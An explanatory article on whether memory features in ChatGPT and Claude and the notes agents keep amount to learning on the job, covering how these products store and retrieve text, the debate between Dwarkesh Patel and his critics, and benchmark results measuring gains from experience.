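# Do AI memory features and agent notes amount to learning on the job?

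## What models forget, and how memory features and notes work

A memory feature in an AI product stores information from past sessions and gives it to the model in later ones. OpenAI added one to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in 2024, and Anthropic added one to its own, Claude, in 2025. AI agents, which work through multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a programming terminal, can do something similar by writing notes to files and reading them in later sessions. Neither memory features nor notes change the model itself, so people dispute whether such a system learns a job as an employee does or only looks up stored information.

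Tests can settle part of that dispute by showing whether a system's work improves with experience and whether the improvement carries over to new tasks. Interpreting those tests requires knowing what these products store, when they store it and how they return it to the model.

### Why a session leaves no trace

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model's output is good enough. Once the model is in a product, the weights normally stay fixed until the company trains a new version. Answering a question does not change them, and neither does being told that the answer was wrong. Some conversations do feed into later training. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI reserved the right to use people's chats and memories to improve its models unless they opt out. It excluded business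 accounts, so a correction that an office worker gives in one of those would not reach the weights this way.

The text that the model receives does change from one moment to the next. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) given to the model when it generates text. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own replies, and any documents or search results added along the way. A new session, whether a chat or an agent run, starts with an empty window except for whatever the product puts there.

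A model can adapt a good deal within a session. Given three invoices coded in the house style, it will usually code the fourth the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model adapts to examples or feedback in the context window, with no change to its weights, and the adaptation lasts as long as the text stays in the window.

Suppose an assistant of this kind drafts a sales report on Monday, and the manager points out that the company subtracts refunds before calculating its margin. The model redoes the figures and gets them right for the rest of the conversation. On Friday the manager opens a new session and asks for the next report. The model's weights have not changed, and the new context window does not contain the correction, so the model again calculates the margin without subtracting refunds.

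A new employee would have needed to be told only once. After a few months of such corrections, she would need fewer of them because she would have a feel for how the finance team counts things. The continual-learning gap is the difference between this employee, who improves over months on the job, and a model that starts each session as it was when training ended. Researchers use "continual learning" to mean getting better at tasks through a sequence of experiences without losing earlier abilities. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) compares chatbots without memory to brilliant interns who forget everything once the meeting ends. Anthropic's workshop announcement, *Agents that remember* (2026), says that the company's own agents lose everything they learned each time a developer closes a session.

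Memory products change what is in the model's context window, not its weights. They save text outside the model and later put some of it back into the window, a step called retrieval. The products differ in who writes the text, when, and how much of it they retrieve.

### ChatGPT: from a list of facts to a background process

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024 and dates the launch to April of that year. The first version kept a list of "saved memories" that ChatGPT could use in later chats. A user could ask ChatGPT to remember something, or ChatGPT could save a detail by itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user explains once that meeting notes should have headlines, bullets and action items at the bottom, and ChatGPT formats later recaps that way. Users could read the list and delete entries, but deleting a chat did not delete the memories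 saved from it.

*Dreaming*, OpenAI's own history of the feature, acknowledges the weaknesses of this design. The system wrote memories only during a conversation, and it relied on strong cues such as an explicit "remember". If a manager merely remarked that the margin looked wrong, the system could easily save nothing. Entries also went stale. For example, a note about an upcoming trip stayed on the list after the trip was over.

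In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on past chats as well as the list. OpenAI did this with a first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that rereads past sessions and rewrites the stored memory. ChatGPT could now pick up details from ordinary conversation without being asked to remember them. That June, free users got a lighter version that covered only recent chats. The list and dreaming ran together for about a year because dreaming was not yet good enough on its own.

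The 2026 system builds on dreaming. ChatGPT's stored memory is now a text that the background process keeps revising as chats accumulate and time passes. For example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to say that the user went there in July 2026. Users can view a summary page, correct it, add to it, and tell ChatGPT which topics to raise. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth of its previous level, which allowed it to start offering them the new system.

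OpenAI judges the result by three tests of good memory:

- Carrying context forward. The evaluation uses prompts that call for a fact about the user. An underwater photographer who asks what to buy for "my" setup should get parts that fit the camera he described months ago.
- Following preferences and constraints. A vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones without having to repeat the point.
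- Staying current. Here the passage of time changes the right answer, as when somebody back home from Singapore asks for a takeaway that is still open.

OpenAI reports improvement on all three. But these tests measure whether the right fact about the user reaches the answer, not whether ChatGPT gets better at a kind of work. A system could pass all three perfectly and still make as many analytical mistakes in its fiftieth sales report as in its first, as long as it kept to the manager's favourite format. The tests suit a personal assistant, but we can learn little from good results on them about the continual-learning gap.

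### Claude: chat memory, files and stores

Anthropic added memory later and now has several versions. From August 2025, Claude could search past conversations in the chat app when a user asked. This is retrieval in its simplest form, and Anthropic says on a help page that the search appears in the chat as a tool call, where the user can see it. Automatic memory followed for business subscribers on 11 September 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025) reported. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it reached paid individual plans from 23 October and free users on 2 March 2026.

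At first Claude's chat memory was a summary refreshed daily. On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced it with separate entries, sorted by category, which Claude reads and updates during the conversation. The entries are short files that the user can open and correct. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, has used the same memory since 25 August. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives an example close to the refund case. If a user explains once in chat how the team defines its metrics, Cowork uses those definitions in every quarterly review deck it builds afterwards.

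OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat products have moved in opposite directions. OpenAI started with notes taken during the conversation and shifted to rewriting in the background, while Anthropic started with summaries written afterwards and shifted to notes taken during the conversation. Each company had a reason to switch. A note taken during the conversation is ready for the next chat, but its writer has to guess what will matter later. A background process has more information to work with, but the result isn't ready right away.

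In September 2025, Anthropic released a memory tool for developers who build their own agents. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes it as file storage outside the context window. The files sit on the developer's own machines, and Claude reaches them only by sending requests that the developer's application carries out. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation gives an example in which a user wants help with a customer's support ticket. Claude first requests a listing of the memory directory, and the application returns two file names, one for customer-service guidelines and one for refund policies. Claude then requests the guidelines file, the application sends the text, and Claude drafts a reply that follows the guidelines.

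Whenever the memory tool is on, Anthropic's system automatically instructs Claude to view its memory directory before doing anything else and to record progress as it works, because the context window might be reset at any moment and anything unrecorded would be lost. For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends keeping a progress log and a checklist of features, and marking a feature complete only after a full test so that the next session doesn't start from a false record.

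Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a simpler arrangement. People can write standing instructions for a project (how to run the tests, which conventions to follow) in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads at the start of each session. Claude Code also keeps its own notes, indexed in a file called MEMORY.md. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, according to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The agent doesn't see the rest unless it looks for it.

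In 2026 Anthropic added memory to Managed Agents, its service for running agents on behalf of developers. The agent sees its memories as a folder of files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents share, so one agent can read a lesson saved during another's session. A company might let every agent read an organisation-wide store but write only to the store of the user it serves. The system logs which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can roll a store back to an earlier version. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the agent sees a short description of each store at the start of a session and opens the files as needed.

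Anthropic announced dreaming for these agents at its developer conference on 6 May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). Dreaming reads an existing memory store and, if the developer wishes, up to 100 past sessions. It removes duplicates and outdated entries and builds a new store from what remains, leaving the original intact (The Decoder, *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*). It also searches for patterns that no single session would reveal, such as a mistake that several agents keep making. Developers can have updates applied automatically or review the changes first (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Dreaming involves no training. An ordinary Claude model reads and writes files, and Anthropic bills for the tokens.

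### Four layers, and what the definition leaves out

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) puts these pieces into one scheme. It defines agent memory as knowledge that Claude gains from its tasks and its dealings with users, and that persists from one session to the next. The definition excludes changes to the weights and in-context learning, which ends with the session. It also excludes compaction, in which a system summarizes a long conversation so that the work can continue in a fresh window. Agent memory is therefore stored text, in four layers, shown here with the manager's correction from Monday.

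| Layer | What it holds | The refund correction in it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The full record of each session: requests, actions, observations | The manager's own words, somewhere in a long log |
| Notes | Observations, rules and plans that the agent picked out | One line: subtract refunds before computing the margin |
| Organised pages | A wiki or the like, with pages by topic and links between them | A sentence on the page about sales reports, with a link to finance's definitions |
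| Injected text | A short text placed in the window at the start of every session | Perhaps the rule itself, perhaps only a pointer to the page |

The lower layers are complete but slow to search. The top layer needs no search, but it takes up room in every session, and any error in it spreads to all of them. 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean account of the article, describes a further use for transcripts, as evidence for checking a note that turns out to be wrong. CLAUDE.md fits the scheme awkwardly because it works as injected text but, where a person wrote it, records that person's experience and not the agent's.

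### One correction, from Monday to Friday

For the refund rule to show up in Friday's report, a chain of things has to go right. It can break at any of these points:

1. The agent writes nothing down. On Monday nothing marks this remark as more important than twenty others. Or memory is simply off, which in Claude's chat app is the default for individual users on business plans.
2. The agent writes down the wrong lesson, say that the manager likes a lower margin. This is worse than no note, because later sessions tend to trust it. In one of Anthropic's experiments Claude noted a landmark in a video game on the wrong side of a mountain and went astray three times as a result.
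3. The note goes out of date. If finance changes its rule on Wednesday and nobody tells the agent, Friday's report will follow the old one.
4. A later rewrite loses it. Any process that merges and shortens notes can drop the detail that mattered, and agents that write to the same page can overwrite one another, as 机器之心 relates of a shared table of contract terms. Dreaming can also mend a bad note by checking it against the transcript, so this step cuts both ways.
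5. On Friday the agent does not look. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026, read its notes before answering less than half the time in one of Anthropic's tests; its successor, Sonnet 5, did so nine times in ten.
6. The agent looks, or the software looks on its behalf, and the note does not come up. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes a system that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked only six memory entries before it saw the task. The right rule appeared on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.
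7. The note is in the window and the model does not act on it. The documentation of Claude Code warns that the longer an instruction file gets, the less reliably the model follows it. And Friday's task may be a forecast instead of a report, so that the model has to see for itself that the rule about refunds applies there too.

The risks compound across the seven steps. If each step independently went right nine times in ten, the correction would survive to Friday a little under half the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). The real odds differ between products, and newer models have clearly improved some of them, most visibly at the fifth step.

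## The case for learning and the case for mere retrieval

Even if all seven steps work and Friday's report subtracts the refunds, people disagree about whether the assistant has learned anything. Sceptics say it only looked up a sentence. Their opponents say the report is right, which is all the manager wanted.

### The saxophone and the podcast

The best-known sceptic is Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) calls the lack of continual learning a huge problem for anyone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all knowledge work, within a few years. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his own production work, hoping to have models tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips worth posting and help him write essays. He rated the models five out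 of ten at these tasks, which ought to suit a language model because they are short and have text as both input and output.

The model's failure to improve bothered him more than its score. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience likes. With a model, he could only keep rewording the instructions, which helped far less, so he still paid a person to do the transcripts.

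Patel explains the difference with an analogy to music lessons. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that a teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails. The teacher then improves the notes for a third pupil. Patel thinks no pupil would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. In the analogy, each new session with a model is a new pupil, and memory features and agent notes are the teacher's notes.

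The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubts that the method is so hopeless. The notes can run to hundreds of thousands of words, with far more available on request. The pupil can build tools and hand parts of the job to copies of herself, and the teacher can send in the same pupil, in the same state of mind, as often as he likes. Mowshowitz adds that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone nearly perfectly. Patel could fairly object that nobody would have learned the saxophone, but Mowshowitz is concerned with the result. The saxophone is also unusually hard to teach in writing, because so much of the skill is in the breath and fingers. Patel needs a further claim about what text leaves out to extend the comparison to office work.

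Patel grants that models do improve within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few suggestions are bad, so he rewrites the paragraph himself and bluntly tells the model to look at the difference. After that its suggestions become useful, but the feel for his style is lost when the session ends. He argues that a summary would not preserve it, because condensing rich tacit experience into text is brittle, at least outside software engineering. Even in software, he has seen Claude Code undo an optimisation that the two of them had worked hard for, because the session summary left out the reason for it.

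Mowshowitz thinks both problems have ordinary fixes. Patel could save a set of his rewritten paragraphs and load them at the start of every session, and a programmer can explain an optimisation in a comment beside the code. The first fix is stronger than it looks because the model's weights do not change. If the model receives Monday's full exchange again on Friday, it regains the feel for Patel's style that it had on Monday. It lost that feel because the exchange was summarised, not because its weights were fixed.

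That works for an afternoon's exchange, but an editor's six months of experience will not all fit in the context window. Somebody or something has to select and condense it, so Patel's worry applies again. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* discusses letting models learn from earlier examples held in much longer context windows. The research group grants that the objection about tacit knowledge has some truth but does not think it necessarily defeats the approach.

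The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, that some fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples) with a bit of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) would probably fix the podcast tools, but that companies don't offer this as an easy feature. This fix changes the model's weights, so it doesn't support the claim that notes are enough. Greenblatt also thought that something other than learning was the obstacle for most useful tasks in mid-2025, and that agents lost to software engineers who had three hours because the agents were easily confused or poor at acting on their own.

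### What the laboratories' spending reveals

Six months later, Patel (2025) noted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build environments where models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this effort is wasted if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't, since human workers don't need a special training phase for every program they might use.

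Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why people are useful. It isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a new colleague can learn both from a few remarks.

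Patel himself raises the counterargument that training a common skill once and copying it is cheaper than having every instance learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and terminals but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. A commenter under a later forum post suggests training in layers: a general model specialised for law, then for one country's law, then for a firm and perhaps a department. This could well work for large professions, but it would not extend to a single laboratory's slides unless each extra layer became very cheap to train.

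The argument from spending seems weaker than the one about tacit experience. Employers send new staff on Excel courses even though people can learn Excel on the job. AI companies' spending suggests that they did not expect models to pick up such skills unaided soon, which few people disputed in 2025, but it gives little evidence about how much models could improve with better notes.

Patel's predicted dates hardly changed between the two essays. In June he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a human does. In December he expected that some company would release a feature in 2026 and call it continual learning, but he thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

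### The memo argument, premise by premise

Patel argues from experience and analogy. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) try to make the sceptical case testable.

The case for mere retrieval starts from the distinction between changing an agent's weights (or another trained part, such as a small set of add-on weights) and changing only the text it receives. Xu and colleagues compare stored text to a diary, which helps its owner only if she opens it and finds the right page, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson always has it with her.

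Xu and colleagues' second premise is a limit on in-context learning. A company might have 100 accounting conventions, for refunds, discounts, foreign currency and so on, with each task depending on how two of them interact, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. The agent's memory holds worked answers for some pairs, and the test covers all 4,950. They assume that, whichever worked answers the model is given, it gets at most a share ᾱ of the other pairs right, with ᾱ below 1. They expect this to hold where the rule for combining the two conventions was missing or rare in the model's training data, as with in-house legal conventions or a clinical protocol written after training ended.

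The claimed gap follows from a short calculation. If the memory holds n of the N possible pairs, the agent can answer those correctly and gets at most ᾱ of the others, so its accuracy is at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) · ᾱ.

To reach a target accuracy of 1 − δ, the memory must therefore hold at least

n ≥ N · (1 − δ − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ)

worked answers. With a target of 90% and ᾱ at 60%, that is three quarters of all pairs, or 3,713 of the company's 4,950. If the company has 200 conventions, it is 14,925 of 19,900. Doubling the conventions roughly quadruples the examples needed, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of conventions.

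A system that trains its weights on the same examples might instead find the rule behind them. According to learning theory, it would then need on the order of (d · log(1/δ) + log(1/β)) / δ examples, where d measures how complicated the possible rules are and β is the accepted chance of failure. If d grows in step with the number of conventions k, retrieval needs on the order of k times as many examples as training. If d stays fixed, the ratio grows like k². This ratio is the gap in sample complexity, the amount of experience each method needs for the same result.

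The theorem's bound depends heavily on ᾱ. If ᾱ rises from 60% to 80%, the company with 100 conventions needs 2,475 stored answers instead of 3,713. At 90% the bound drops to zero and the theorem no longer separates the two methods. Better notes can also raise ᾱ, for example when the manager writes down how refunds and discounts combine instead of adding another worked case. Xu and colleagues accept all of this. They also make a generous assumption for the training side, that it has a suitable learner able to represent the true rule. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model may fall well short of that. They did not compare the two methods on a leading model with equal computing power, so the theorem shows where retrieval could fall behind but doesn't establish that it does.

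Their third premise concerns context-independent competence, which is what an agent can still do without the notes, transcripts and rules it has acquired. An agent that only writes notes has the same weights after a thousand sessions as at the start, so this competence cannot rise. Xu and colleagues call such an agent a frozen novice. They cite a 1981 study by Chi and colleagues, in which beginners grouped physics problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, while experts grouped them by principle, such as the conservation of energy. On this account, an expert has reorganised her knowledge as well as added to it.

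A system with fixed weights loses whatever it gained from its notes when they are taken away. This is true by definition, and nobody in the dispute denies it. A defender of notes can ask why anyone would take them away, since we do not judge accountants without their ledgers. But in practice, a system sometimes fails to retrieve the notes it needs. A worker who has absorbed the refund rule can apply it without first realising that they should look it up. Competence that doesn't depend on notes therefore matters most where retrieval is unreliable, and it will matter less if retrieval keeps improving.

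Xu and colleagues also describe a result that would refute their claim about performance. Their test compares four versions of one model: one retrieves past episodes, one retrieves summarised rules, one trains on its experience, and one combines retrieval with training. Each version sees the concepts only one at a time and is then tested on combinations it has not seen, with equal examples and computing power. If a version with fixed weights consistently matches one that updates them, their claim is false in that field, and retrieval may be enough there. This is a large concession given the paper's title, because it leaves the practical question to experiment and settles only the definition of memory in advance.

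### If the system improves, why ask where the knowledge is?

The main argument for calling this learning is that an employer uses a whole system: a model, its notes and the software around them. If the hundredth sales report is better than the first because of what happened in between, the system has learned in the sense that matters at work, whether the improvement is stored in the model's weights or in its notes.

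*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed version. Its author assumes that nobody finds a good way to update a model's weights during use and asks how far notes could go. After each task, the model writes short memories, such as the language a company prefers, which stay permanently in its context window. It also writes detailed documentation of what it did and found, which it saves to disk for later sessions to consult.

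The author admits that this works only moderately well so far and blames the models' limited skill at taking notes. To write a good memory, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and how that copy will react to the wording. Companies could train this skill directly. A model would finish a task and write notes, and a fresh copy would use them to attempt another task. The reward would depend on both results, with a penalty for length. Most of the later tasks would resemble the first, but about a tenth would be quite different, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. The author had not tried the scheme.

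Space for memories seems manageable on the post's figures. If half of a million-token context window is kept free for the current task, ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens of new memories each would fill the other half in 50 days. The author supposes that a more capable model may be out by then, which would inherit the memories and compress them. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last well over a year. The author concedes that notes supply information but do not make the model more intelligent. In this plan, gains in intelligence come only with the next model.

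One commenter thinks the plan mistakes looking things up for skill. The commenter argues that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context window but cannot reach the level of the best human players with a similar amount of practice, and that making models larger does not seem likely to change that. The post's author replies that Claude can play an invented game after reading the rules and some examples, though with mistakes. If Claude writes down why it made them, it should play better in the next session, and so on. The commenter does not deny such progress, but thinks notes will not give a model the kind of fluency a specialist has in a theory that her own project is still developing. Neither offers a measurement of how much repeated note-taking would help.

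Another commenter compares memory features to his own notes. He remembers less of what he writes down because he knows he can look it up, whereas an expert's knowledge has become part of how she thinks. The post's author suspects that people need to internalize knowledge this way only because they can hold about ten things in mind and read about ten words a second. A model can hold a million tokens and read thousands of times faster, so reading its notes may be closer to remembering. That may be right, but a model may not use all the text in its window, as Claude Code's documentation warns about long instruction files.

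Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further and denies that the gap matters much. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argues that continual learning as Patel describes it makes no difference to the path AI is on. He expects somebody to solve it eventually, and a new type of AI to result. He calls the problem a "nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers from more useful work. In a passage that Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) quotes, Lambert expects continued scaling to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". His forecast is about results, so if he is right, systems should perform better over time, whatever the mechanism.

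Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is also optimistic. According to Transformer, he said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested continual learning is less difficult than it seems. *Prosaic Continual Learning* credits him with describing the approach of using context and memory earlier, on Patel's podcast. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution within 2026. Both work for a company that sells memory features, and Amodei's remark, as reported, does not describe the evidence.

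Some of Patel's critics accept his diagnosis and dispute only his dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, told him that their one serious disagreement was over when AI will learn flexibly on the job. Kokotajlo gave it even odds by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange. He also quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who thought the limitation might last only until somebody finds a trick that removes it. *AI 2027* imagines companies fine-tuning models on fresh work data every week and later every day. None of this supports the view that saving notes is enough. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel. In May 2026, the researcher Andrew Lampinen still described a growing sense that continual learning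 is one of the widest gaps between humans and AI, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*

### Notes for facts, training for expertise

A middle position is that notes work well for facts and procedures, but expertise also requires consolidation, meaning that selected experience ends up in the weights. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of the start-up Engram, hold a version of this view. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Biderman says people should never give up their notes and sticky notes. Asked whether a separate memory database is true memory, Lin doesn't choose a side and expects the various tools to come together. She thinks companies neglect one of these tools, which is training models on each company's own material with the methods that made them good at mathematics and code. Engram sells this kind of training,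 so its founders have a commercial reason to find notes insufficient.

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's *why we need continual learning* argues that in-context learning is enough when the answer, or the pieces of it, already exist somewhere. The essay sees a strong case for changing the weights when the work requires real discovery, when an adversary keeps adapting, or when the knowledge is too tacit to put into words. A note is enough for the refund rule, because one sentence states it completely. The biologist's eye for macrophages is probably a case for changing the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* offers a reason for the difference: changing the weights could let a model form new abstractions, while a note has to work with the ones the model already has.

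Xu and colleagues hold a view close to this middle one. They recommend retrieval for anything recent, personal or likely to change, because people can inspect stored text, limit who sees it and delete it. They would use training as a separate channel for lessons that have to hold without the notes, with checks before each update and a way to undo it. They acknowledge that this channel isn't ready. Training a network on new material can overwrite what it knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and a false lesson is harder to find and remove in the weights than in a file. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident, and calls such forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, want the weights to keep changing throughout a system's life because they think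 the world is far too complex for any finished model of it.

Once the terms are defined, two questions of fact remain in dispute. The first is whether performance rises with experience, compared with the same system with its memory wiped before every task. Patel's essays suggest little improvement in tacit skills, while *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts an improvement that grows as models get better at taking notes. The second is whether the gain transfers to different kinds of tasks and lasts when the rules, the tools or the model change.

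## Whether agents with notes get better with experience

Lorica points out that an agent can get 95% of its tasks right without having improved, because it may have been that good on its first day. A score that rises over time is also weak evidence of improvement, since the later tasks may be easier. To address both problems, researchers compare the agent with a stateless baseline, in which the same system does the same tasks but has its memory wiped before each one. The gain is the score with memory minus the baseline score. Anything else that makes a task easy or hard for the system affects both scores, so the gain measures what the memory contributed.

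A system that already scores 0.90 out of 1 can gain at most 0.10, so it helps to divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with memory − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score)

An agent whose score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 has a normalised gain of 25%, while one that goes from 0.90 to 0.95 has a gain of 50%, although it added half as many points. The measure comes from education research, where Richard Hake used it in 1998 to compare ways of teaching mechanics.

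### Six jobs with something to discover

In June, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) published *Continual Learning Bench*, a benchmark built around this measure. It has six jobs: querying an unfamiliar database, fixing bugs in two Python projects, forecasting furniture sales, mapping occupied radio channels, estimating survival from a fictional disease, and playing poker against opponents with fixed habits. Each job is a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure, such as the database's naming conventions or an opponent's weakness. A model cannot have learned this structure in training, so it has to infer it while working through the problems. Two or three experts in the field reviewed whether each job was realistic and whether a worker with memory would improve at it.

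In the database job, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews, stored in ten tables with deliberately cryptic column names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. For each question the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries. A correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of that budget used, and a wrong one earns nothing. Suppose the question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that has already noted the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93. Without the note it needs two or three and scores 0.87 or 0.80. After question 20, a migration changes the database. For example, it adds a column of new electronics prices but leaves the old column in place, so an agent that relies on its old notes will keep reading outdated prices.

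Asawa and colleagues ran every system but one five times, varying the order of the problems where the job allowed it. Averaged over the six jobs, these were some of the normalised gains:

| What carries over | Model | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
| Claude Code's conversation, compacted as it grows | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% |
| A notepad that the model keeps updating | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% |
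| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| ACE, which updates a playbook of lessons after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% |
| A notepad that the model keeps updating | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% |

All of these systems did better with their experience than without it. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. This holds for the notepads in this table and for ACE, the most expensive system they tested. But Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad did slightly better than the full history, by less than the margin of error.

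The two results for Sonnet 4.6 bear most directly on Patel's worry that summarising loses what matters. With notes, the model gained about 70% as much as it did with the full record. Summarising therefore lost something, but far less than the saxophone analogy suggests. Keeping the full record was practical only because these sequences are short, with 12 to 120 problems each.

The gains varied widely between jobs. With its full history, Sonnet 4.6 clearly learned to forecast sales and map radio channels, but it showed almost no gain in poker, the disease studies or bug fixing. The bug-fixing result is the most surprising, because people use agents most heavily for software and Patel himself expected text to work best there. Claude Code had a normalised gain of 65.1% in sales forecasting, where an agent could keep its own code and fitted statistical models from one year's forecast to the next.

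The benchmark can rank systems against each other, but it can't yet show how they compare with a human employee. In the bug-fixing job, the maximum score requires solving every issue in a single step, which no programmer could do, so 25.4% doesn't mean a quarter of what a person would have learned. Work on human baselines is still under way, according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the public leaderboard run by one of the benchmark's creators.

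Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, such as question 21 in the database job, when the agent has only its older experience to use. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, when the agent gets feedback from the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. It adapted faster with its full history or in Claude Code. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, had almost no stability. They improved while conditions stayed the same but lost the benefit when conditions next changed.

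The leaderboard's figures differ slightly from the paper's, with a gain of 24.1% for both Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6 with full history. In late November 2026 it still listed only twelve systems, none using a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, from April. The best evidence on newer models comes from Anthropic.

### The same database with newer models

For *The components of agent memory*, Anthropic reran the database job on its Managed Agents service. Anthropic was testing its own product on tasks it chose, but the set-up is close to the office case. Claude answers each question in a new session, then receives the correct answer and can write notes. Only the files in its memory directory carry over to the next question.

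According to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, memory raised the average reward of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838 and that of Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. The maximum on this job is 1.0, so the normalised gains are

- Opus 5.5: (0.838 − 0.655) / (1 − 0.655) ≈ 53%
- Sonnet 5.5: (0.833 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) ≈ 53%

These figures are probably conservative, because an agent could score 1.0 only by answering every question without querying the database. If it needs at least one query per question, the maximum score is 14/15, or 0.933, and both models achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement.

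The 53% is for the database job alone, while the 25.4% in the table above is an average over six jobs, so the two figures don't show that learning from experience doubled within months. On the database job, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 already had a normalised gain of 43.6% in one continuous conversation. The newer models did better than that even though they had to rely entirely on files, which is harder. This is a real improvement on one job, but Anthropic's rerun gives no evidence about the other five, including those where Sonnet 4.6 hardly learned at all.

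The models differed most in what they wrote down. 机器之心 describes Sonnet 4.6's memory as scattered files of untested guesses about why an answer was wrong. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to follow a mistake through to a hypothesis, a test and a rule for next time, and it usually recorded how it had confirmed the rule. Opus 5's reward rose from 0.564 to about 0.82, a normalised gain of around 60%. The 5.5 models started from a higher baseline and reached about the same level with memory.

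Sonnet 4.6 often didn't read its notes, and its score nearly doubled when Anthropic instructed it to read them first and to test its hypotheses explicitly. The stronger models needed only to be told that the notes folder existed. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when Anthropic gave them a badly chosen rule, which was to record only their failures. This fits the prediction in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that notes would become more useful as models got better at taking them.

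Other agents still take poor notes when left to themselves. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) discusses Continual-ARC, a benchmark of small grid puzzles in which each puzzle comes back later with a new input, so a stored method would help but a stored answer would not. Wrong answers and requests for demonstrations count against a budget of 16. Researchers ran three agent frameworks on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and the notes these kept unprompted saved almost none of the budget. One framework loaded its notes on nearly all of the 175 returns, but they contained only general advice. When the researchers told the same frameworks to keep one working program per puzzle, the notes saved between 17% and 62% of what learning could have saved. This specific instruction helped, whereas Anthropic's hurt, probably because this one named what was worth keeping and Anthropic's excluded most of it.

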